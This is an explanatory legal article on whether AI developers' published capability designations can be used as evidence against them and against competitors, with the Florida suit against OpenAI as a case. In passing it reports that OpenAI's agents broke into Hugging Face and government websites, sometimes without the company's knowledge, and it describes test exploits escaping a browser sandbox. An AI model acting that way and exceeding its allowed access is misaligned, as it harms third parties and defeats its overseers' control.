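# AI developers' own capability designations as evidence in legal proceedings

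## What developers declare about their models, and what a lawsuit must prove

A capability designation is an AI developer's statement that one of its models has reached a danger threshold the developer set for itself, or that the developer is treating the model as if it had. The thresholds concern abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone with modest training make a biological weapon, or breaking into well-defended computer systems without a human operator. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have issued designations since 2025 and tied extra safeguards to them.

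These statements are public, and they come from the people best placed to know what a model can do. Someone injured through the misuse of a model will want to use them as evidence in court, as may a regulator bringing an enforcement action or a government accusing another of breaching a treaty. Whether the law allows this against the developer, and against its competitors as well, depends on what the developer declared and what the party bringing the case has to prove.

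### From threshold to safeguard

A developer designates its models' capabilities under a framework, a published policy that sets capability thresholds and the safeguards each one triggers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had done so by December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

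OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what the tools of 2021 offered. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can engineer a dangerous agent from start to finish through laboratory equipment with no human involved. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. For a Critical model, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), the rules also call for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

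A developer cannot test for such thresholds by letting someone attempt an attack, so it runs substitutes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a coding model, describes one set of substitutes. OpenAI's staff looked at past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and operating consistently enough to do damage at scale. They matched a benchmark to each skill and set a passing score for each, which they call a canary threshold. OpenAI described passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for a model to be designated High, partly because the simulated networks in its tests have no defenders who might notice and disrupt an intrusion.

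A model designated High can perform only slightly better than one that is not. OpenAI had judged that GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of High on operational consistency. Its successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, matched it on the hacking challenges and scored 90% against its 87% on the benchmark that OpenAI uses to measure consistency. OpenAI designated the new model High because it met every threshold.

People then have to decide based on the evidence. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results with the company's leadership. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review at every stage from research to public release, with a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board overseeing the determinations. Outsiders contribute evidence but do not certify the result, so the designation remains the developer's own statement. METR (2026), for example, spent ten business days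 examining whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was speeding up AI research, and stated that it had not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

The safeguards that followed from Claude Opus 4's designation in 2025 included classifiers that watch conversations in real time and block help with weapons, rewards for people who find ways around those classifiers, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights (the parameters that make up the model). One of those controls limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's secure systems, which makes theft harder because weights are large files. Anthropic's policy at the time required the higher standard of safeguards when a model reached a capability threshold, and also when the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it.

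Developers also revise their thresholds. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI was revising its framework. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, records new versions of the company's thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research. A lawyer who wants to rely on the word "High" has to establish which version of the framework defined it at the time.

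### The wording of real designations

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic announced that it was applying its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). The company said that it had "not yet determined" whether the model's capabilities required them. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explained that it had prepared the measures in advance because it expected its next models to be increasingly likely to meet the threshold. It reserved the right to remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out not to meet it. Some readers found this confusing. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had, and whether the distinction meant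 that the company had not technically broken an earlier commitment.

OpenAI took a similar position on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and operates software for its user. *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI chose to treat the launch as High in biology although it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI reused the statement about evidence nearly word for word for a GPT-5 model the following month. Fortune (2025), however, explained the classification as meaning that the model can give novices meaningful assistance, which OpenAI had declined to assert. A juror could easily read the classification the same way.

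On 5 February 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, its first model to receive that designation. The wording was again that OpenAI "cannot rule out" the capability. The release drew a complaint that the company had not followed its own framework. Both companies were by now making what can be called precautionary designations, in which the developer acts as though the model has crossed the threshold because it cannot rule that out, without finding that it has.

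On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. Twenty-five days later, it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". It cited expert-led tests in which Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine. Astra had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control. When OpenAI released the model on 3 September, it repeated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra "meets our Critical threshold", without qualification. By late October, Help Net Security reported, OpenAI had made a second Critical model, the much cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra, available to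 all its paying ChatGPT subscribers on four plans.

Anthropic's September 2026 statements use a newer label, CB-1, for a model that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". Three weeks later, it wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that "we treat Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities", although it had found only modest differences between the two models in its tests. It used the same "treating it as" wording for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The change from "judge" to "treat" may be only a drafting habit, but it would matter a good deal in litigation because the first sentence states a finding about the model and the second describes how the company has decided to behave.

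### Four statements inside one designation

In a single designation, a developer can make a claim about a model's capability, acknowledge uncertainty, announce a decision to add safeguards and promise future conduct. The law has different rules for each, so it helps to separate them before asking whether a court would accept the designation as evidence.

The claim about capability is a statement of fact about the model. OpenAI's 1 September sentence about Astra is the clearest example. Such claims can also favour the developer. Anthropic stated that neither Mythos 5.1 nor Opus 5.5 reaches CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, though it held the judgment on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". If that judgment proved wrong, an injured person would have good reason to quote it.

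When a developer says it is unsure what its model can do, the statement is mainly evidence of the developer's state of mind. For example, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out a High capability in GPT-5.3-Codex. That is poor evidence that the model could carry out a serious attack, but much better evidence that the company had considered the possibility.

Adding safeguards is an action as well as an announcement. Anthropic's classifiers were running on Opus 4 whether or not the company ever found that the model needed them. Developers often add an assurance, as OpenAI did when it declared that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. That assurance is an opinion about whether the safeguards are adequate, and it doesn't establish anything about the model's capability.

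A developer's promise about its future conduct is neither true nor false when made, so the later question is whether the developer kept it. Anthropic promised to keep evaluating Opus 4 for weapons capabilities. In its 7 August announcement, OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and AI safety organisations on testing Astra. The same announcement acknowledged uncertainty and reported a decision to pause internal work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, but it did not claim that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI made that claim only in September. Many of the most important promises are in the developer's framework itself, and the designation triggers them.

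### What the injured person has to prove

Most people injured through an AI model would sue for negligence. In the United States, negligence is a matter of state law, so the rules can vary between states. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) found little if any case law on companies that develop general-purpose models. Courts sometimes impose strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, on abnormally dangerous activities. Special rules also apply to defective products, though courts have mostly declined to treat software as a product. A designation matters most in a negligence claim, which has four elements.

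A plaintiff must first show that the developer owed a duty of care. Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care towards people their activities foreseeably put at risk, and an AI developer can owe this duty to a victim with whom it has no contract. The duty is less certain when a third party uses the developer's product to cause the harm. Some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from suits over foreseeable misuse because they thought such liability undesirable or hard to administer, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to divide similarly over AI.

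Breach means falling below the standard of care, the level of care that the law requires. This is usually the care a reasonable developer would have taken in the circumstances, which a jury normally decides with the help of expert witnesses. Violating a safety statute can be strong or even conclusive evidence of breach. Courts also give considerable weight to a company's failure to follow its industry's safety practices.

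To prove causation, a plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened if the developer had taken proper care. Criminal misuse by someone else can break the causal link if the developer could not have foreseen it. Proof can also be hard to get, since a person whose bank login was stolen may never learn that an AI model was used, let alone which one.

Damage is the loss the plaintiff suffered. Physical injury and property damage easily qualify, while the law gives narrower protection against emotional and reputational harm and very little against diffuse harms such as election interference. A designation is a statement about what could happen, so it cannot help a plaintiff prove damage.

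In an American civil case, the plaintiff must prove all four elements by a preponderance of the evidence, which means the jury must find each one more likely than not. This standard is much lower than the criminal one, but a precautionary designation can still fall short of it. A developer can truthfully say that it cannot rule out a capability when it thinks the chance is one in ten. So a plaintiff who needs to show that the model had the dangerous capability, and who offers only the developer's "cannot rule out", has not met the burden. The parties settle most viable claims before judgment, though, and a statement that would not win a trial may still raise the settlement amount.

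A plaintiff can use a designation in three ways to prove these elements. First, it can be evidence that the model could do what the developer declared, which bears mainly on causation. Second, it can be evidence that the developer knew of the danger and could foresee the misuse. That knowledge matters to both duty and breach, and it is at issue in the litigation over the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Third, it can serve as a measure of care. If another developer saw the risk and added safeguards, a jury may ask why the defendant did not. Bodies outside the industry already hold up designations as a standard. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended in *Risky Business* that other developers follow OpenAI's example in classifying ChatGPT agent as High "even without definitive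 evidence of risk."

### Two developers and one date

A hypothetical case makes the uses easier to test. On 1 March, Developer A declares its new model High in biology as a precaution, because it cannot rule out that the model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. It adds safeguards the same day. On 1 June, Developer B releases a comparable model without such safeguards. On 1 September, third parties misuse both models, and people suffer injuries. On 1 October, Developer A tightens its safeguards.

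Nothing on this scale has happened, but people do make worrying requests of this kind. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* describes an Anthropic report on activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, its systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research planned at a military research institute. The research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever, to spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic acknowledged that such work could also help develop vaccines. The report covers attempts the company caught, and Mint mentions no injuries from them.

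The victims of A's model can quote A's own statement from March that it could not exclude this danger, so A will struggle to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable. Breach will be harder to prove, because A did add safeguards, and the victims must show that reasonable care required better ones. A's precautionary wording also does not prove that the model helped the attackers. For that, the victims need the records of what the attackers asked and how the model responded.

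The victims have an attractive argument that Developer B breached its duty, because B left out precautions that Developer A, a direct competitor, had announced three months earlier. But B will object that it should not answer for another company's caution about another company's model. B can also dispute causation. The attackers got past A's safeguards as well on 1 September, so the same safeguards on B's model might have stopped nothing. The victims would then need evidence about the particular requests, showing that A's filters would probably have blocked the ones B's model answered.

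Developer A, the more careful of the two, is the one that has publicly stated doubt. Its October changes add to the evidence against it, because the victims of its model will want to tell the jury that A could have made those changes in March instead of a month after the injuries.

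## When a designation counts as an admission

The victims of Developer A's model will open with what A wrote on 1 March, and their lawyers will call it an admission. Under Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern trials in the US federal courts, a company's words can count against it even if they were not damaging when it published them. The judge asks who made the statement and against whom the other side is offering it. A may have published its designation proudly, as proof of how careful it was, and the victims can still read it to the jury. Many people assume otherwise because an "admission" in everyday speech is something a person would have preferred to keep quiet. The committee that drafts the rules dropped the word from the heading in 2011 because of this confusion, and "party statement" is a clearer term.

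### Statements against interest and judicial admissions

Courts exclude hearsay mainly because the opponent had no chance to cross-examine the person who made the statement. A company cannot reasonably make that complaint about its own words. If OpenAI thinks a plaintiff has misread a system card, it can call the people who wrote the card as witnesses to explain it.

Rule 804(b)(3) admits a statement against interest by anyone, party or not, if it was so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The speaker must also be unavailable, for example because they have died or no court can compel them to attend. A plaintiff suing the developer that made the designation never needs this rule. A plaintiff suing one of that developer's competitors might try it, but would probably fail, because a court can usually order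 the developer's evaluators to testify. It is also hard to argue that the developer harmed itself by announcing extra safeguards, which customers and regulators tend to welcome. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), a criminal case, the Supreme Court limited the rule to the parts of a statement that are themselves damaging. On that approach, a judge would have to separate the developer's acknowledgement of danger from its account of its own diligence.

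A judicial admission is a formal concession inside a lawsuit, such as a fact that the defendant accepts in its written answer to the complaint. It settles the point unless the judge lets the party withdraw it. A party statement, such as a developer's announcement of a capability designation, is evidence that the party can still dispute. The developer can tell the jury that the announcement was overcautious, or that later tests changed its mind, and the jury decides whom to believe.

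A plaintiff can try to turn a party statement into a judicial admission. Under Rule 36 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, one side may send the other written requests to admit particular facts. Someone suing OpenAI could ask it to admit that GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three of the canary thresholds it set for cybersecurity. If OpenAI admitted this, the fact would be settled for that lawsuit but no other.

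The rule on party statements admits a statement only against the party that made it. Anthropic cannot use the rule to show a jury its own judgment that Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. It would have to call a witness instead. But if a plaintiff introduces only part of a designation, Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets the developer require the rest to be introduced where fairness requires it. A plaintiff who tells the jury that OpenAI treated a model as High should expect OpenAI to add immediately that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached that level.

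### Who speaks for a developer

The rule on admissions covers what a company publishes in its own name, what it adopts as true, what its authorised spokespeople say, and what its employees say about their own work while employed there. A designation on the developer's website is the easiest case, since the plaintiff only has to show that the page is genuine.

Adoption is harder to prove. If a developer reprints an outside tester's alarming result in its system card and bases its own conclusion on it, a plaintiff can argue that the developer has accepted the result as true. That argument is much weaker if the developer prints its reasons for disagreeing alongside the result.

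The rule for employees covers much more than official announcements. If an evaluator writes to a colleague that a model ran a whole attack by itself, the plaintiff can offer the message against her employer because it concerns her job, even if nobody authorised her to speak for the company and the message stayed internal. Draft designations, test reports and safety committee notes can be admitted in the same way unless a privilege protects them. A court may therefore see a carefully worded public designation alongside much blunter internal remarks.

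An ordinary witness must have seen or heard what she describes, and may give opinions only within limits. Neither restriction applies to a party statement. The standard example is *Mahlandt v. Wild Canid Survival & Research Center*, a 1978 federal appeals court decision. A small boy was hurt in an enclosure where an employee of a wolf centre kept a wolf. The employee had not seen what happened, but he left a note for the centre's president saying that the wolf had bitten a child. The trial judge excluded the note because its writer had no first-hand knowledge, and the jury found for the defendants. The appeals court ordered a new trial, holding that the note was admissible against both the employee and the centre. It also held that minutes of a board meeting about the incident were admissible against the centre, but not against the employee, who had not taken part in the meeting.

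A designation is similar to the note about Sophie, because the executives who approve it did not run the tests themselves and "High" is a judgment about what the results mean. A developer cannot get its designation excluded on either ground, although it can ask the jury to give it less weight.

The main cases against AI developers are in the state courts of California and Florida, which have their own evidence codes. Both codes admit a party's own statements and those it has adopted or authorised, so the published designation is admissible in both states. The codes differ on statements by ordinary employees. Florida's section 90.803(18) closely follows the federal rule, so the evaluator's message would probably be admissible there. California has no equivalent provision, and section 1222 of its code requires that the company authorised the person to speak for it on the subject. Judges decide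 this by looking at the speaker's rank and usual responsibilities. A chief scientist would probably qualify but a junior evaluator probably would not, so a plaintiff in San Francisco would need another way to get the message admitted.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex wording, clause by clause

A plaintiff can therefore easily get a designation admitted against the developer that made it. How much the designation proves depends on its wording. OpenAI's designation of GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity is the most useful example because each clause has a different effect.

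OpenAI began by calling this "the first launch we are treating as High capability" in that field. The clause proves that OpenAI made a decision and when it announced it, but by writing "treating", OpenAI did not state a finding about the model.

OpenAI then stated that it was "activating the associated safeguards". A plaintiff can use this to establish which protections OpenAI had promised, before trying to show that they were missing or broken. Later in the same document, OpenAI called those safeguards "a necessary precaution". That is an opinion about what care the situation required, and it is admissible as a party statement even though OpenAI was not testifying as an expert. It would also make it awkward for OpenAI to argue at trial that the safeguards were optional.

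OpenAI's lawyers would emphasise the next clause, "We do not have definitive evidence that this model reaches our High threshold", and a jury may reasonably read it as a denial. But a civil plaintiff does not need definitive evidence, and a company could truthfully write this sentence while thinking it 70% likely that the model had crossed the threshold. The wording also suggests that OpenAI had some evidence. A plaintiff can require OpenAI to choose a witness to speak for it, and can ask that witness under oath how much evidence there was and whether anyone at the company estimated a probability.

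Finally, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that the model might be capable enough. In a medical case, *Jones v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1985), a California appeals court held that a mere possibility that a drug had caused a patient's illness was not enough and that she had to show a reasonable medical probability. OpenAI would argue that any claim based on this clause alone was insufficient for the same reason.

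In the document's most damaging sentence, OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as "the first model to pass all thresholds across all three evaluations". It added that the model had shown proficiency in the three skills OpenAI had identified behind past severe cyberattacks. Both statements are unhedged findings. OpenAI would respond by pointing to the limits it listed beside the results. The hacking challenges follow paths scripted in advance, and the consistency benchmark covers only web applications. OpenAI also ran 34 of that benchmark's 40 tasks because of technical problems.

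The document's biology results would also help both sides. In tests, GPT-5.3-Codex scored below the median expert's 42% on correcting laboratory protocols but above the median expert's 22.1% on virology troubleshooting. OpenAI said it counts a refusal to answer as a success when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that refusals do not lead it to underestimate the model. Its lawyers could use this to argue that its internal assessments deliberately err on the high side. They would have more trouble with a loosely worded passage where OpenAI wrote that it was applying the same safeguards as for other "models that reach this designation". The word "reach" implies a finding that OpenAI had otherwise taken care not to make.

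OpenAI could also ask the judge to exclude the designation under Rule 403, which allows a judge to keep out relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, or of misleading the jury, substantially outweighs its value as proof. California and Florida apply much the same test. OpenAI's best argument is that "High" sounds like a high probability of harm, when it is the name of a category that OpenAI invented and applied to the model as a precaution. A judge is unlikely to exclude the designation, because witnesses can explain the term. The judge would more likely require the plaintiff to show the jury the framework's definition, or tell the jury to treat the designation as evidence of what OpenAI knew, not as proof of what the model could do.

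Relevance is a stronger ground for exclusion. A cybersecurity designation has little to do with a case about a biological weapon, and admitting it could lead the jury to think the model was dangerous in general.

### The same words against a competitor

The position is different for victims of Developer B's model who want to use A's March designation to prove that a model of this generation could help a novice make a weapon. B did not make that statement and cannot cross-examine the people who did, so the designation is hearsay against B. Even if the victims got past the hearsay rule, they would need an expert to explain why a finding about A's model is reliable evidence about B's.

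The business records exception may apply because frameworks require developers to assess each major model in a regular way. Federal Rule 803(6) admits a record, including an opinion, that someone with knowledge made at the time as a regular practice of the business, unless the circumstances suggest it is untrustworthy. A's test logs and internal evaluation reports might well qualify. The public announcement is further from the people who ran the tests, and B would argue that A wrote it for customers and regulators. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a railway's accident report as an ordinary business record because the railway made such reports mainly with litigation in mind. The California and Florida rules are harder to satisfy because a designation is largely an opinion. California's covers records of an "act, condition, or event" and omits opinions, and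 Florida's admits an opinion only if the person who gave it could have testified to it.

A plaintiff might also argue that a system card is a scientific publication. The federal exception for learned treatises allows an expert to read from a work that experts accept as a reliable authority. Courts trust such works because their authors write for fellow professionals and risk their reputations if they are wrong. A system card is a company's account of its own product, and usually no independent journal has reviewed it, so few judges would accept it as a learned treatise to support a claim about a particular model. In Florida, a lawyer may use authoritative publications only to cross-examine an expert. California limits its exception to authors who are "indifferent between the parties" and to facts of general notoriety, which would exclude almost any disputed claim that a defendant's commercial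 rival makes about a model.

Expert reliance is the most practical way to use A's work. Under federal Rule 703, an expert may base an opinion on inadmissible material if others in the field would reasonably rely on it, and AI safety researchers do read competitors' system cards. The victims' expert could compare the two models' scores on the same tests and conclude that B's model was about as capable as A's. But the expert could not usually tell the jury about the designation itself, because the judge may allow that only if its value in helping the jury assess the opinion substantially outweighs the prejudice. Florida has adopted the same restriction. In *People v. Sanchez* (2016), the California Supreme Court barred experts from presenting hearsay about a case's facts to the jury as if it were true. The victims therefore need an expert who has done some independent work, ideally by testing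 B's model.

Plaintiffs suing developer B can avoid the hearsay rule if they offer developer A's designation only to show that B had been warned, because that purpose doesn't depend on whether the designation is true. They would have to prove that B knew or should have known of A's announcement, and the judge would tell the jury not to treat the designation as evidence about B's model.

The simplest course is often for the victims to subpoena A's evaluators to testify about what they tested and found. B can then cross-examine them, which removes the hearsay problem. This approach is expensive and A has good reason to resist it, but the testimony is stronger evidence than the announcement.

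If the victims of both models sue A and B together, the jury will hear A's designation anyway, since it is admissible against A. B can ask the judge to instruct the jury to disregard it when deciding B's liability. Lawyers doubt that jurors follow such instructions well, so B would probably ask for a separate trial. The same difficulty has come up in a case against several developers. In November 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, a group of nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop all five companies from developing the most advanced models. Their complaint quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, on the danger that AI could destroy civilisation. Amodei's words are party statements against Anthropic, and Musk's are party statements against SpaceX. Neither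 man's words prove anything against Google unless Google has adopted them.

### England and the civil-law countries

The barrier protecting B exists mainly in American law. In England, the Civil Evidence Act 1995 removed the bar on hearsay in civil cases. Judges, who usually sit without a jury, decide how much weight to give hearsay, considering whether the party relying on it could reasonably have called the original speaker as a witness and whether the speaker had a motive to misrepresent. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), the Court of Appeal allowed the family of a man killed in a light-aircraft crash to rely on the official accident report, including the investigators' expert opinions. A's designation would not have the authority of an official report, but an English judge could still consider it, with suitable caution, in a case against B.

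Courts in civil-law countries such as France and Germany generally have no hearsay rule either, and judges weigh the evidence freely. In both countries, however, a confession made in the proceedings binds the party much as a judicial admission does. The French Civil Code defines a confession as a declaration in which a person acknowledges as true a fact that may have legal consequences against them, and it leaves the weight of a confession made outside court to the judge. OpenAI's statement that Astra "meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold" could fit that definition, but a company that says it cannot rule something out has acknowledged very little as true. The wording of a precautionary designation would therefore matter at an earlier stage in France than in the United States, where the statement is admissible regardless of its wording.

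### Florida v. OpenAI

No court is known to have ruled on whether a capability designation is admissible. Florida's suit against OpenAI makes more use of an AI developer's own words than any other government case. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June in a state court in Highlands County, names five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, as defendants. It makes ten claims, including unfair and deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance, over harms such as suicides, violence and the collection of children's data. Under the trade practices statute, the state can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, meaning one where the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. OpenAI's own statements are an obvious source of evidence for what it knew.

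The state quotes many of OpenAI's own statements. It cites the company's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which warned that the model might respond to unsafe requests by "giving advice on committing crimes", and argues that OpenAI had known of the danger for years. It also quotes a 2025 post in which OpenAI acknowledged that an update to GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". Both are straightforward party statements, since OpenAI published them about its own product.

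Other quotations would be harder to use at trial. Altman's remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" comes from an interview published in June 2015, and OpenAI announced its founding that December. He is a defendant, so his words are admissible against him if they are relevant, but OpenAI could object that nobody can speak for a company that does not yet exist. The state also relies on press reports of what OpenAI employees said about rushed safety testing, which raise two problems that a designation on the company's website does not. A newspaper's account of a remark is itself hearsay, so the state would need testimony or a document from the people concerned. If a speaker is anonymous, it is also hard to prove that they worked for OpenAI.

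Yet the complaint cites no capability designation. It mentions the Preparedness Framework once, alleging that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's testing even though the framework required extensive evaluation. It quotes OpenAI's 17 July 2025 announcement of ChatGPT agent as an example of marketing that exaggerated what the product could do, but omits that OpenAI classified the product as High capability in biology the same day. The complaint probably leaves this out because a biology designation is almost no evidence of whether a chatbot is safe for a suicidal teenager.

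The state's motion for a temporary injunction, filed on 28 September 2026, is closer to the subject of the frameworks. The state asks the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida. It relies on the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) describes these as cases in which OpenAI's systems broke into other companies' servers and government websites, sometimes without the company's knowledge. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* quotes the motion's central claim that "Defendants admit that they provide a service without fully knowing how it works". This is the state's summary of recent comments by Altman and other technology leaders. The court would have to look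 at what each of them said, and only OpenAI's people can make an admission for OpenAI.

Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* identifies some of the speakers. Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" unless it could make an extremely strong case that they would stay under human control. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, wrote that "broader interventions are required". Both spoke about their work while employed at OpenAI, so Florida's rule covers their statements. Paul Christiano, a new board member, said that he saw "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. A single director does not automatically speak for a company, so the state would have to show either that he had authority to do so or that he was already on the board and the subject fell within his role. WLRN reports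 that the motion also quotes Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. He wrote his criticism after leaving OpenAI, so it is hearsay against OpenAI.

Neither WLRN nor Tom's Hardware mentions a capability designation among the statements the motion quotes. If the state left one out, it passed over some of the best evidence available. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had declared in its own name, without the hedging of its earlier designations, that GPT-6 Astra met the company's Critical threshold in cybersecurity. That declaration would be more useful than Altman's general remarks about risk to a judge deciding whether to restrict the development of new models. OpenAI would also find it hard to argue that the word "Critical" was unfairly prejudicial, because an injunction hearing has no jury.

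OpenAI's public response has mostly not addressed what its statements prove. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, pointed out that the company had already paused training its most capable models, and called for rules covering the whole industry, "not just one company". The Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* reported that a spokesperson said ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime", referring to the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which prompted the state's investigation.

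OpenAI first tried to move Florida's suit to federal court, but a federal judge, Aileen Cannon, sent it back. According to *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026), she ruled that relying on the breach of a federal law did not turn a state consumer protection claim into a federal case, and that federal law had not completely displaced the state claims. Florida's evidence code will therefore govern the suit. Families and survivors of the university shooting have sued OpenAI separately in a Florida federal court, where the federal rules of evidence apply. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the company asked that court in November to dismiss their amended claims, arguing that they had no basis in established law.

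According to Tom's Hardware, the state argues that to obtain the injunction it needs to show only a "clear legal right" to relief, which it can do by showing that it is likely to win. The statute it relies on provides for orders effective throughout Florida, so it is doubtful that the court could control model development elsewhere. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to the Hindustan Times. By then, eight more states had sued OpenAI, asking courts to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

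## Designations as proof that a developer knew of a risk

A developer's uncertainty protects it much less when a plaintiff uses the designation to show what the company knew before anyone was hurt. In American tort law, this knowledge affects whether a developer is liable for someone else's crime, whether it had a duty to warn, and whether a jury can award punitive damages. Courts can find a crime foreseeable on fairly little knowledge, but they require a great deal before allowing punitive damages.

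### Crimes by other people

A developer sued over a crime will argue that the criminal's choice to commit it broke the chain of causation. Under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law that many judges follow, this argument fails if the likelihood of such a crime is one reason the defendant's conduct was careless. In *Landeros v. Flood* (1976), the California Supreme Court applied the rule to a doctor who had allegedly failed to recognise that a young girl's injuries came from beatings. He sent her home, where she was beaten again.

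Developer A's designation goes a long way towards meeting this test. The biology threshold describes a novice making a known weapon with the model's help, and A added safeguards because it could not rule that out. The victims will tell the jury that A described the crime in writing six months before it happened. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought in 2024 that developers' general acknowledgements of serious misuse would tend to make such misuse foreseeable. A designation is stronger evidence because it links the danger to a particular model on a particular date.

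The victims don't have to show that A foresaw the details. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), where a car crashed into a telephone booth and injured the man inside, the California Supreme Court held that the phone company needed to foresee only the general character of the accident. But the same court was stricter about deliberate crime in *Wiener v. Southcoast Childcare Centers* (2004), where a man drove through a nursery's fence to kill children. It held that an earlier accident in which a vehicle went through the fence had not put the nursery on notice of a murder. A's biology designation would likewise be weak evidence that A could foresee a thief using the model to empty someone's bank account.

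An organisation's own risk assessment can be powerful evidence that it knew of a risk. In 1985, security planners at the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey warned that terrorists could drive a bomb into the public car park under the World Trade Center. The authority kept the car park open, and in 1993 terrorists bombed it that way, killing six people. A jury later found the authority negligent and assigned it 68% of the fault. New York's highest court overturned the verdict in 2011, but only because the authority had made its security decisions as a government body and so had an immunity that private developers lack.

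Rulings on foreseeability are less predictable than these cases suggest. Van der Merwe and colleagues call it a "pliable" concept, because judges sometimes describe an injury as unforeseeable when they think liability would be unfair. A judge who thinks it unfair to hold a developer liable for AI misuse might dismiss the case despite A's designation.

### Whom a developer should have warned

Manufacturers must warn about dangers that they know of or could have discovered. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court held that even under strict liability the plaintiff must show that the danger was known or knowable, given the best scientific knowledge of the time. A's designation is good evidence that the danger was known, if the court accepts that a model is a product.

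It is less clear whom A should have warned. Manufacturers usually warn their users, but a person building a weapon already knows it is dangerous, and the people he attacks are strangers to A. California courts are reluctant to require warnings to the public at large. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, and he did so within a day. The state's Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn the neighbourhood because he had not threatened an identifiable child. The victims of an attack would face the same objection if they sued A. A could also reply that it warned the public by publishing the designation.

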